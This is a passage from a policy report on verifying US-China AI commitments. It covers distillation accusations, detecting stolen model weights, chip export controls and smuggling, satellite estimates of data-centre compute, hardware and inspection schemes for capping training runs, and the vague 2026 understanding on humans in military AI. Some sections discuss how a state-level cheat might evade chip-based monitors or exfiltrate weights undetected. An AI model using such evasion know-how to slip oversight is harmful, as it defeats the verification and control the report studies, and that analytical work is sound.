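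The result would still be open to argument, because the accused companies may have plenty of old data, buy conversations from resellers or query other American models. Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can stop the practice. A commentary on Just Security, an American law and policy site, also argues that the American developers' technical defences are insufficient and that the government should therefore act.

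### What an auditor would have to see

Anthropic and OpenAI know more about their own traffic than any government does, but they also benefit from accusing Chinese competitors of copying. Such accusations suggest that a cheaper competitor owes its quality to them, which helps them persuade customers and investors to pay more. Osmonbekov connects the complaint about Alibaba to Anthropic's plans to list its shares, since buyers will want to know how easily others can copy its product. In its February post, Anthropic also argued that the distillation campaigns strengthened the case for limiting China's access to advanced chips, a policy it already supported.

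None of this makes the accusations false. Anthropic's own treatment of other people's work does not either, although it gives critics an easy reply. Fortune (2026) noted that the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries.

Anthropic is freer to name Chinese companies than Palo Alto Networks was, because it has no Claude sales in China to lose. It may also claim too much in its reports. American rivals can correct one another to some extent, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all benefit if the public believes that Chinese models are copies, so none of them has much reason to publicly question the others' evidence.

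An independent auditor could test the accusations, but would need to see several things:

- **The request records**, with times, addresses and payment details, for the accounts attributed to each laboratory and for a sample of similar accounts that Anthropic decided were innocent. The second group would show how often the method points at the wrong customer.
- **The rules for attribution**, written down before the auditor sees the cases, including how many matching details it takes to name a company.
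- **Resellers' records** showing who bought access, which might separate Alibaba's traffic from DeepSeek's when both used the same accounts.
- **The accused companies' training data**, to find out whether the answers went into a model. Nobody outside those companies can show this fully, though some of the requests Anthropic saw may come close.

The accusers could provide the first two. Anthropic has published an error rate for its automatic filters, which block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases, but neither of its two disclosures gives an error rate for its attributions.

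Privacy is a serious obstacle to auditing the records, because they contain customers' conversations, and by Anthropic's account some of them include live passwords for a Russian government database. An auditor would probably have to work on the company's premises and report only conclusions. The Frontier Model Forum, with which OpenAI shared information about its case, could not conduct a credible audit because its members include the accusers. A university group of the kind Egloff proposed for cyber attribution would be more suitable, especially with members from outside the United States and China.

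Outsiders could have tested the allegation that Moonshot was showing its customers Claude's replies without any of these records. A researcher could have sent the same questions to both services and compared the answers. This would have worked only while the relaying continued, so Anthropic would have had to tell someone independent before it closed the accounts.

### Stolen weights

Investigators would look for the theft of model weights as they would for any other break-in. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte. Unit 61398 took several times as much from one of Mandiant's victims, so size alone would not protect the file. The size does help defenders detect a theft, because a developer keeps its weights in few places and can monitor who opens them and how much data leaves. Security companies could do much of this work with the tools they already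 use, and their evidence about the intruder would have the same strengths and gaps as in other intrusions. They would find less evidence if an employee copied the file onto a drive.

Distillation requires repeated queries to the owner's model, and each query leaves a record. Someone who steals the weights can run the model for years without contacting the owner again, so the owner cannot see how it is used.

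The theft might still come to light if the thief released the model for others to download. Models that different teams train separately end up with different weights, while a modified copy usually keeps a recognisable resemblance to the original. A neutral examiner with both sets of weights could compare them without showing either company the other's file. A resemblance between the weights would be much stronger evidence than similar answers, which could come from distillation or from similar training data. The comparison would not help if the thief kept the model private, as an army or intelligence service presumably would.

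The 2015 promise fits weight theft much better than distillation. Weights are plainly confidential business information, and copying them over a network without permission would be theft by any ordinary definition. Purpose would again be a difficulty, however, if a government stole a model for its own codebreakers.

The incentive to steal weights may also grow as distillation gets harder. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which it does not offer to the general public. Distillation requires querying a model, so a laboratory without access would have to break in or recruit an insider to obtain it.

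An AI company has much less reason to publicise the theft of a model's weights than the distillation of a model. Accusing a competitor of distillation suggests that the company's models are good, whereas admitting that someone took the weights would expose poor security and could alarm customers, investors and the government. Public silence about weight theft is therefore weak evidence that none has happened. Investigators hired by a victim would know, but the kind of contract that limits what incident responders can publish would probably stop them from saying so.

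## Computing power: what outsiders can see of chips and data centres

Someone who steals a model's weights still needs chips to run it, and training a leading model from scratch takes tens of thousands of them. That many chips fill buildings that use as much electricity as a large town, so computing power is much easier to see from outside than a copied file. Several private groups now publish estimates of where the computing power is and how much each building could provide. They know far less about who uses the buildings and for what, and governments' rules depend heavily on both.

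### Export rules, and limits that nobody has signed

No state has promised another to limit its computing power. The main rules in force are American export controls, which cover advanced chips that depend on American technology. An investigator who exposes a ring smuggling these chips into China has therefore caught companies breaking American law, but has not shown that China broke an agreement.

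The controls do contain conditions that somebody has to check. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department stopped presuming that it would refuse sales to China of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets terms for considering each sale. Among them:

- Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
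- The buyer must screen its own customers, so that barred companies cannot use the chips over the internet.
- The exporter must list remote users in China, Russia and six other places, or owned by companies there.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment.

The laboratory must have no financial interest in any party to the sale. It is a private verifier with an official mandate, which Mandiant and CrowdStrike never had. Its work ends before the chips leave the country, so it can confirm that they are no faster than the licence allows but learns nothing about what the buyer does with them.

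Until November, export controls mostly did not cover rented computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a note from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 official opinion that export rules did not apply to providing computing power through the cloud. A Chinese company could therefore use chips in Malaysia that no one could ship to Beijing without a licence.

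Since 19 November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required exporters to get a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Exporters also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a high risk of diversion, though American buyers are mostly exempt.

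Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's note, puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance. This score multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a 2022 chip that analysts use as a standard unit, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres already over the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

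The rule also exempts the systems that online shops and social networks use to recommend things to customers. Applying the rule requires knowing who rents the chips and what they run, which a photograph of the roof does not show. The Commerce Department says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and threatens them with penalties such as import restrictions. Evidence from private firms about a data centre in Malaysia could therefore count against Malaysia's government, even though it has signed no agreement on the matter.

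Limits on AI training itself exist only as proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and two colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs. All four work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. The usual measure of size is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. A 2023 American executive order, since revoked, required companies to report runs above 10^26 operations, and that figure remains a common reference point.

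Interest in such limits has grown. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* connects this interest to a July 2026 request from AI company staff for government work on tools to pace automated AI development. Neither the US nor China has signed an agreement setting such limits.

### Reading a data centre from above

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, maintains a public database of large AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how it gets from a photograph to a number of chips:

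1. Researchers find a site through news reports, permits or satellite images. An AI data centre usually has cooling equipment outside or on the roof, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation.
2. They count the cooling units and their fans in images sharp enough to show 30-centimetre details. A statistical model, based on the specifications of hundreds of products, converts the count into the amount of heat the equipment can remove.
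3. Nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat, so the cooling capacity gives an estimate of the computers' power use.
4. They infer which chips the owner was probably installing at the time, and divide the power by what each chip needs.

Each step adds error. A cooling unit's real capacity can be as much as twice or as little as half what the model predicts, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch found smaller errors where it could compare the model with another source, such as a known number of chips. The model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of the other figures, but Epoch had adjusted the model using the same comparisons, so that range probably understates the model's error. Epoch also estimates that its figure for a site's computing equipment is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value four times out of five.

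Epoch has disclosed one large error. Its model at first put Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin at 1.5 gigawatts because the researchers had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. They noticed because a building of that size could not plausibly use so much power, but they might have missed an error half as large.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* shows how much satellite images can reveal about a data centre. It reports that land clearing for the campus, in Inner Mongolia, began in October 2023 and that the first AI building was running by June 2025. The evidence that it was running was a smear of false colour, which some satellites record when a cooling fan is turning. In March 2026, vapour rose from the first building's cooling towers but not from the second's, which still had a crane over it. By mid-May the second building's fans were turning and cars stood outside. A third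 building was running by August. Epoch put the total at 170 megawatts of computing equipment, equivalent to about 81,000 H100s.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, calculate that this is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Anyone can buy the same images and check the dates, much as other analysts could check Kaspersky's work on the forged Olympic file. The number of chips is harder to check, because the estimate assumes that Huawei installed its Ascend 910B and 910C chips and relies on a reported figure that racks across the surrounding district are about 76% full. Forecasts are even less certain. The database projects 351 megawatts by early 2028, while the article, published six days after the database entry was updated, gives the campus up to 286 megawatts for AI.

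Epoch estimated in December 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. Most entries are American, partly because American local governments put building and air-quality permits online. Epoch says that sites under 100 megawatts can escape notice, and that some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious cooling equipment outside. The November threshold of 760 H100s corresponds to about one megawatt, a hundredth of the size below which Epoch expects to miss some sites.

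Epoch gives its data away, so it has less reason to exaggerate than a company with something to sell. It isn't fully independent, because OpenAI, whose data centres it tracks, paid for one of its mathematics benchmarks. SemiAnalysis, a competitor, sells its own satellite-based model to companies, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The federation also notes that Epoch's published method doesn't explain in detail how to interpret an image, so two careful analysts could reach different counts from the same one.

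### Inside a Huawei chip

TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart and sells its analysis, can sometimes identify who made the chips in a building, which satellites cannot show. In October 2024 Reuters reported that TechInsights had opened a Huawei Ascend 910B and found silicon made by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer. American rules had barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020.

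TSMC notified the US government and suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the part in Huawei's chip. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Sophgo to its list of restricted companies. TSMC's reaction is strong confirmation that it made the part, since it had a clear interest in finding otherwise.

Dismantling one chip proves that a forbidden part reached Huawei, but it cannot show how many did. CSIS later reported, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than two million of these parts.

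TechInsights needs only a sample chip, which a private buyer can often get, and does not need Huawei's consent. Its position resembles that of a security company working from victims' computers. Its customers include chip makers that compete with Huawei, but another firm with the same chip and equipment could expose a false finding.

Production estimates are another way to judge what Huawei can achieve. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's main bottleneck in 2026 is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI chip, and that Nvidia has about 73 times as much. Epoch expects that ratio to fall to 11 by 2028. It thinks that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply that year, Huawei's output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. These forecasts would look very different if Chinese memory makers improved faster than Epoch expects.

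### Smuggled chips and rented ones

A June 2025 CNAS report estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle figure of 140,000. If they were all H100s, 10,000 chips would fill a modest data centre of about 14 megawatts, and 140,000 would need almost 200 megawatts. The range is wide because the evidence comes indirectly from online offers, traders' accounts and a small number of prosecutions.

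The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in three months. Prosecutors have since confirmed that chips are smuggled on a large scale. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that a Texas company had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of chips that smugglers had exported or tried to export. That is much less than the press and think-tank figures, as one would expect, since only some smuggling reaches court.

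Nvidia long maintained that its best chips were not reaching China, but on 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee otherwise. He expressed regret and said that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He said Nvidia itself had complied with the export rules.

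The most useful part of the testimony concerned Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed was diverting chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

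A manufacturer can ask to inspect its chips and stop supplying a customer who refuses, which gives it more influence than any analyst with a satellite photograph. But it loses revenue when it cuts off a customer. Huang told the senators that Nvidia was learning about Megaspeed's possible affiliates "through media reports, just as you are". Huang is not a neutral witness either, because he had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. Still, the admission went against the company's interest and its earlier position, so it is good evidence that smuggling occurs. It does not narrow CNAS's range, because Huang gave no number.

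Renting probably matters more than smuggling. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian trade report citing the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign computing power that China uses remotely at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The first figure is about twelve times the capacity of the Horinger campus. The forecast dates from October, before the American rule on remote access, so the 2027 figure may already be too high. At the Senate hearing, committee chairman Tim Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

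Governments do not necessarily know more than outsiders about a country's computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives an outside estimate of China's chips in case Washington has no credible one, though its analysts hope that Washington secretly does. They argue that the US government cannot know how China is using computing power without information about who rents it.

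### From megawatts to a training run

If a satellite image shows a new site and an analyst concludes that it can use 100 megawatts in total, how large a model could its owner train there?

An H100 needs 700 watts, but the rest of the server, the network and the cooling also need power, so a reasonable total is 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, a 100-megawatt site would hold about 71,000 chips. It would hold 50,000 with a wasteful design that uses 2.0 kilowatts per chip, or about 83,000 with an efficient one that uses 1.2.

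During a large training run, an H100 might sustain 4×10^14 operations per second, about 40% of its top speed on the 16-bit numbers common in training, because it spends time waiting for data from other chips. At that rate, 71,000 chips would perform about 2.9×10^19 operations per second and finish a run of 10^26 operations in about 40 days.

The answer is different for newer chips such as Nvidia's B200, from the generation after the H100. The version used in the B200 server needs about 1.2 kilowatts, or about 2.5 kilowatts after multiplying by Epoch's allowances for the rest of the server, the network and the cooling. The B200 is also about two and a half times as fast as the H100. The table's figures for Huawei's chips are scaled down from Epoch's figures for Horinger, with the same allowance for cooling, and are given in H100 equivalents.

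| Chips in a 100-megawatt site | Number | Sustained operations per second, each | Days for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 at 2.0 kilowatts | 50,000 | 4×10^14 | 58 |
| H100 at 1.4 kilowatts | 71,000 | 4×10^14 | 40 |
| H100 at 1.2 kilowatts | 83,000 | 4×10^14 | 35 |
| B200 at 2.5 kilowatts | 40,000 | 1×10^15 | 29 |
| Huawei Ascend, as at Horinger | equal to 40,000 H100s | 4×10^14 | 73 |

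An analyst who cannot tell which chips are inside could say only that the run would take between one month and two and a half. Estimating the site's power from an image adds further error. If the true power were 1.4 times higher or lower than 100 megawatts, the estimate of 40 days for H100s at 1.4 kilowatts each would become 29 or 57 days.

The calculation does set an upper bound on the site's computing. If the site ran H100s at this speed for a whole year, it would complete about 9×10^26 operations, so its owner could not have trained a model with 10^28 operations there in that time. If two governments set their limit at 10^28 operations, an image could be enough to clear the site. An image could not rule out a breach of a 10^26 limit, because the owner could reach that total in weeks and spend the rest of the year on other work. The owner could reach 10^24 in less than ten hours.

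Images of a data centre do not show whether its chips are training one enormous model, training a hundred small ones or answering customers' questions, because the fans turn in the same way in each case. Developers can also spread a training run over several sites, and an owner can rent out half a building without changing anything on the roof. Computing capacity is not a complete guide to what a developer's models can do, because a developer can save computing power by distilling someone else's model.

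### Checks that need the host's permission

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four tasks: confirming that the declared models came from the declared training, testing those models against the agreed rules, accounting for everything that the known data centres did, and making sure there are no hidden ones. It treats satellite images and other public information as a supplement to stronger methods, most of which work only if the host government or company lets someone in.

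**Inspections** are the simplest method. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave. States could start this at once. The inspectors would also need to know that the first count was complete, so Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings. Only a few companies can make advanced chips, so there are far fewer factories to monitor than places to hide chips.

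A chip could log traces of what it runs for later checking. It could also prove roughly where it is by answering messages from servers around the world. Since no signal travels faster than light, the time each reply takes limits how far the chip can be from that server. The proof depends on a secret key stored in the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built optional location software of this kind, which a smuggler would not install.

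Chips that transmit information about their owners also create suspicion. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its H20 chips contained back doors or tracking features. A Chinese inspector would worry just as much that American chips were producing false logs.

**Workload checks** test whether a data centre's owner is telling the truth about its activity. The owner lists every job, and the verifier re-runs a sample in a separate data centre that both sides trust. Devices on the cables can compare the traffic between chips with the declared jobs, and power meters can show whether those jobs account for the electricity used. The verifier then checks whether any unexplained computing time is too short to hide a forbidden run.

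In six months, the 71,000 chips at the 100-megawatt site provide nearly 13 million chip-days (one chip-day is one chip working for one day). A run of 10^26 operations needs about 2.9 million, so the owner would have to account for about 78% of the site's chip-days before a verifier could rule out the run. If the owner had ten such sites and could link them for one run, that share would rise to nearly 98%, because the unaccounted chip-days from all ten could be added together.

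A cheaper option is to make forbidden training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of perhaps 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to anything outside it. The slow connections could carry answers to customers but not the far larger flow of data that training requires. An inspector could check the cables without reading any code.

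A large secret run needs many engineers, any of whom might disclose what can't be detected from the hardware, either in an interview or through a protected channel for whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues consider interviews and whistleblower channels the closest to ready, but whether they work depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal those people are.

| Check | Readiness in late 2026 | What private actors could do |
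|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site | Usable as soon as a host agrees | Testing companies could count chips, seal racks and review camera footage |
| Records and location from the chip | Early versions exist; a state could probably defeat them | Chip makers would have to build it; security companies could try to break it |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Needs small changes to existing equipment | Network companies could install the links and auditors could inspect them |
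| Traffic and power monitoring, with re-runs | Still research; no data centre that both sides trust | Universities could develop the tests and help run a shared data centre |
| Interviews and whistleblowing | Usable now, with uncertain results | Lawyers, journalists and charities could receive reports and protect sources |

Private companies have a clearer role here than in cyber attribution. The January export rule already involves an independent laboratory in licensing, and a treaty could have similar companies count chips. But the rule requires an American laboratory, and China would be unlikely to let an American company judge its data centres. The two governments would need either a company from a third country or a pair of companies that checked every site together.

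### The joint paper of November 2026

The earlier studies differ mainly in emphasis. Scher and Thiergart rely more on access and argue that on-site inspectors can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. Baker and colleagues want six largely independent layers: the chips' own records, network devices, sensors such as power meters, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each could in principle detect a violation alone, so a violator would have to evade all six.

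Both studies assume an opponent with the resources of a state, and they mostly agree on how ready the verification methods are. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the great majority needed years of research before they could be used. They thought that one device, a secure processor attached to existing chips to check what those chips are doing, could probably be ready in under two years. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified, but warned that a cheat could probably get round the chip-based and device-based layers until engineers had built and tested them properly.

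On 24 November 2026 the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that brings Chinese and Western researchers together, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). Its twelve authors include Chinese researchers, which matters because the earlier studies were written from an American or British point of view. Scher and Thiergart, for instance, note that international cooperation might prove unnecessary if export controls and strong security preserved the American lead, which a Chinese official is unlikely to consider a good starting point for an agreement.

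Shih and colleagues begin with the politics, drawing on past cooperation between the two countries, then ask how to turn a broad goal into a specific claim that somebody can check. An inspector could measure compliance with a promise to run no training job above a stated size, for example, but not with a promise to develop AI safely. They group the methods into oversight-based verification (checks by people and institutions), proof-based verification (evidence from the computation itself) and infrastructure-based verification (controls on the hardware). These groups seem to cover much the same ground as the six layers.

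They reach more modest conclusions than the earlier studies, describing methods of varying maturity and calling for further research, testing and discussion with governments and industry. This modesty, two years after Scher and Thiergart's estimates, is a sign that the technology has advanced more slowly than its supporters hoped, although it may also reflect the caution needed to get twelve authors from rival countries to sign the same text.

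The most practical suggestion in the joint paper is research that both sides can trust. If American and Chinese engineers designed a monitoring device together, each side could look for back doors before anyone installed it. This would make a flaw harder to hide, though each side might still suspect the other of keeping one to itself. Baker and colleagues also recommend voluntary trials in companies' data centres and contests in which outsiders try to defeat the equipment. Companies such as Mandiant already break into their clients' systems to find weaknesses, and they could start attacking these devices before either government agrees to anything.

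## Military AI: the November 2026 understanding on human involvement

On 20 November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told the broadcaster CNBC that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved when armed forces use AI. Bessent had just returned from Shenzhen, in southern China, where the two presidents had met the day before. China's account of the meeting is so different that it is unclear whether Xi promised anything new. Whether a person takes part in a military decision is also much harder to check than the number of chips in a data centre, which inspectors can count if the owner lets them in.

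### What Bessent said

Bessent put the promise in three ways, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

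"SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The wording about "any military decisions" would cover a program that picks a route for a supply convoy, while the other two versions cover only "major" actions. The version about launching an operation is also very hard to break, because a major operation takes thousands of people and somebody is always involved in starting it. A government accused of breaking the promise would say it had agreed to this version.

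### What China said

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account of the same meeting, reports Xi as saying that the two countries should work together against the safety risks of AI and make sure that it "always remains under human control". The account does not mention weapons or military operations. Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) quotes the Chinese account of the leaders' September meeting in Washington, which already said that AI "must be kept under human control".

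Other documents from that week do not fill the gap. Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen on the day of the meeting. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) summarises its contents as UN reform, fuel supplies, international courts and the undesirability of nuclear war. *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the three promised to talk about nuclear risks but set no timetable. When a reporter raised the Trump–Xi meeting at the Chinese defence ministry's monthly briefing a week later, the spokesman talked about stable relations between the two armed forces and did not mention AI (China Military Online, *2026年11月国防部例行记者会文字实录*, 2026).

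After Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Bessent said that the two countries would start a dialogue on AI, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed it within days, according to Malay Mail (2026). China does not appear to have similarly confirmed the military promise in November.

A disagreement from September may be a better guide. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports the White House's statement that the two leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry, in an answer that The Beijing News published on 26 September, said only that it respected the American term, which is a courtesy rather than an agreement to use it.

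Bessent also had a reason to play up the conversation, because officials had said beforehand that the trip would produce no tariff deals. He presented the promise on military AI as one of the trip's main achievements, though it had not been among the aims he announced on 11 November. Phoenix's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives those aims as a channel for the two countries to warn each other of AI risks and an exchange of methods for testing models.

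Xi probably said something that Bessent could fairly describe as agreement, since China has long favoured human control and has not contradicted him. But the public evidence is much stronger for a shared principle than for a specific promise about military operations.

### The nuclear statement of 2024

The earlier promise on nuclear weapons was firmer. President Biden and Xi met in Lima in November 2024 and, according to the American account that Lonergan quotes, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* describes this as the first such agreement between the two countries, after months of reported Chinese reluctance to discuss nuclear arms at all. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV still repeats the promise in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026), which says the leaders also agreed to develop military AI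 prudently and responsibly.

| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reported it | Both governments | An American minister, in a television interview |
| What it covers | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Major" military operations, or "any" military decisions |
| What people must do | Keep control | Be involved |
| Means of checking | None | None |

"Control" is a stricter standard than "involvement". An officer who watches a screen while software chooses targets is involved, but has control only if there is time to understand the choice and stop it. The 2024 statement also covers only one kind of decision, which both governments already reserve for their top leaders.

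The two armed forces know how to write rules and review them. American and Chinese officers met in Shanghai on 18–20 November, while their presidents were in Shenzhen. According to China Military Online, they assessed the past year's compliance with a written code for encounters between their ships and aircraft. The promise on military AI has no published text and no meeting to review compliance. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted more than a week after the summit that neither side had explained how the promise would work. A detailed text was never likely, because Trump had rejected global regulation of AI on the day he met Xi, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

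### The undefined terms

Every important word in Bessent's versions has a loose reading and a strict one.

| Term | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| SI, or AI | Only very advanced systems | Any software that learned from data, including a missile's image recognition |
| Major | An invasion or a large bombing campaign | Any attack that could kill someone |
| Operation, action or decision | The campaign as a whole | One drone's attack on one vehicle |
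| Launched | The order that starts the campaign | Every shot fired during it |
| Involved | Somebody switched the system on | An officer examined this target and approved the attack |
| Autonomous | Nobody could have stopped the system | Nobody approved this particular attack |

The loose readings are plausible. In a 2018 paper for UN talks on autonomous weapons, China proposed a definition that covered only weapons that, among other things, nobody could switch off once they had started. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, so a ban on that basis would restrict little. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, as revised in 2023, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which does not require a person to approve every attack. Both governments could therefore continue building weapons that choose their own targets and believe they were keeping the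 promise.

### The same strike, with and without a person

Suppose that Belmar, one of the two invented neighbours, fires a missile that hits a fuel depot in Arden at 4.10 in the morning. In one version, an officer in Belmar's command post studies the depot on a screen and approves the launch at 4.02. In the other, software finds the depot in satellite images and fires by itself because someone changed a setting the week before. In both, Arden's radar records the same flight path and investigators find the same fragments and crater. Only Belmar's records and the officer's memory would show whether a person approved the launch.

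The five questions for judging compliance have different answers here than they did for hacking. Arden knows that something happened because the depot is on fire. It can probably tell who did it from the fragments and the radar track, although widely sold drones make this harder. If Belmar's armed forces fired the missile, Arden can also show that a state was responsible, since a state answers for its forces whether or not a person approved the launch. Security companies often struggled to show state responsibility for hacking.

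Arden would have difficulty showing that the strike broke the promise, because it would need to know what happened inside the command post and what "involved" means. Nobody has the authority to rule on either question.

Some signs of automation are visible from outside, but each has an ordinary explanation:

- **Speed.** If a gun returns fire within a second, no person chose that shot. But somebody may have put the gun in automatic mode that morning, as crews have done for decades with the guns that defend warships against missiles.
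- **Numbers.** A force that hits 300 targets in ten minutes probably did not study each one during the attack. An officer could have approved the whole list the night before, carefully or with one click.
- **Lost radio contact.** If a drone goes on chasing a lorry after Arden has jammed its signal, it is steering itself. Its operator may still have picked the lorry before the jamming began.

An intelligence agency might intercept the order or notice that there was none. It would have the usual reasons not to publish what it heard, and finding no order is weak evidence that none was given, because the agency may have missed it.

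A human can also be present without making much difference. CCTV relays a September 2026 CNN report that an American patrol on the high seas was preparing to board a merchant ship that intelligence had identified as carrying nuclear material. At the last moment an officer rechecked the intelligence and found that an analyst had produced it with the help of a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. CCTV is owned by the Chinese state and had good reason to repeat a story about American carelessness, but the reporting was CNN's.

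If the officer had not checked, people would still have been involved at every stage, from the analyst to the boarding party. The boarding would have satisfied all three of Bessent's versions even though a software error had caused it. Other ships would have seen an ordinary interception, much like one based on a bad tip from an informant. The public knows about the chatbot only because somebody told a journalist.

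### What outside investigators have found

Researchers outside government have learned a good deal about which military AI systems exist by taking weapons apart and by reading purchase records and military scientists' publications.

The Institute for Science and International Security, an American nonprofit, reported in *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts* (2023) that a Russian attack drone contained an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small computer built to run AI programs such as image recognition inside a machine. This proves that the drone had enough computing power to recognise a vehicle without help from its operator, but not that it ever did so, because the same computer could simply keep the camera locked on a target the operator had selected. If examiners recovered readable flight records from the memory chip, they might find the operator's command and when it was given.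 That would be the best physical evidence available, but examiners could recover it only if the chip survived and its contents were not encrypted.

A case from Libya shows how hard it is to verify human involvement in an attack. In 2021 a UN Security Council panel of experts reported that forces in Libya had hunted retreating fighters with weapons such as the Kargu-2, a Turkish-made drone. The panel said the weapons were programmed so that they could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". Newspapers reported this as possibly the first time a machine had decided to attack people. The manufacturer, STM, replied that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. The panel had published little evidence of which mode the drones were in, so readers could not tell whether an operator had ordered the attacks. The panel could not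 settle the question even with an official mandate, which a security company lacks.

Purchase records cover far more systems than wreckage does. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, identified 343 contracts for AI equipment among more than 66,000 Chinese military purchase records from 2020. The equipment included autonomous vehicles and software for analysing intelligence and recognising targets. The records are good evidence of what the Chinese army wanted and who sold it, but they do not show whether the equipment worked, whether units used it or whether an officer had to confirm the targets that the software suggested. The most sensitive purchases are also the least likely to appear on a public website. The contracts are now six years old, and military AI has changed a great deal since.

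Published research can reveal a military project before an army buys or uses anything. In November 2024 Reuters reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science. They had adapted Llama, a downloadable model from the American company Meta, into a military chatbot called ChatBIT. They trained it on 100,000 records of military dialogue and wrote that it was meant to help with intelligence and operational decisions. The paper shows that army researchers could build such a tool and wanted to, but it does not say whether the army had put ChatBIT into service. Researchers also tend to exaggerate the usefulness of their prototypes, and many prototypes are never developed further.

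These findings would help check a promise not to build something. If two governments had promised not to build drones that can identify people without human help, a recovered drone with software for doing so would be strong evidence of a breach. The Shenzhen promise concerns human involvement at the moment of decision, so an army can own every system in these reports without breaking it.

### The supplier as a witness

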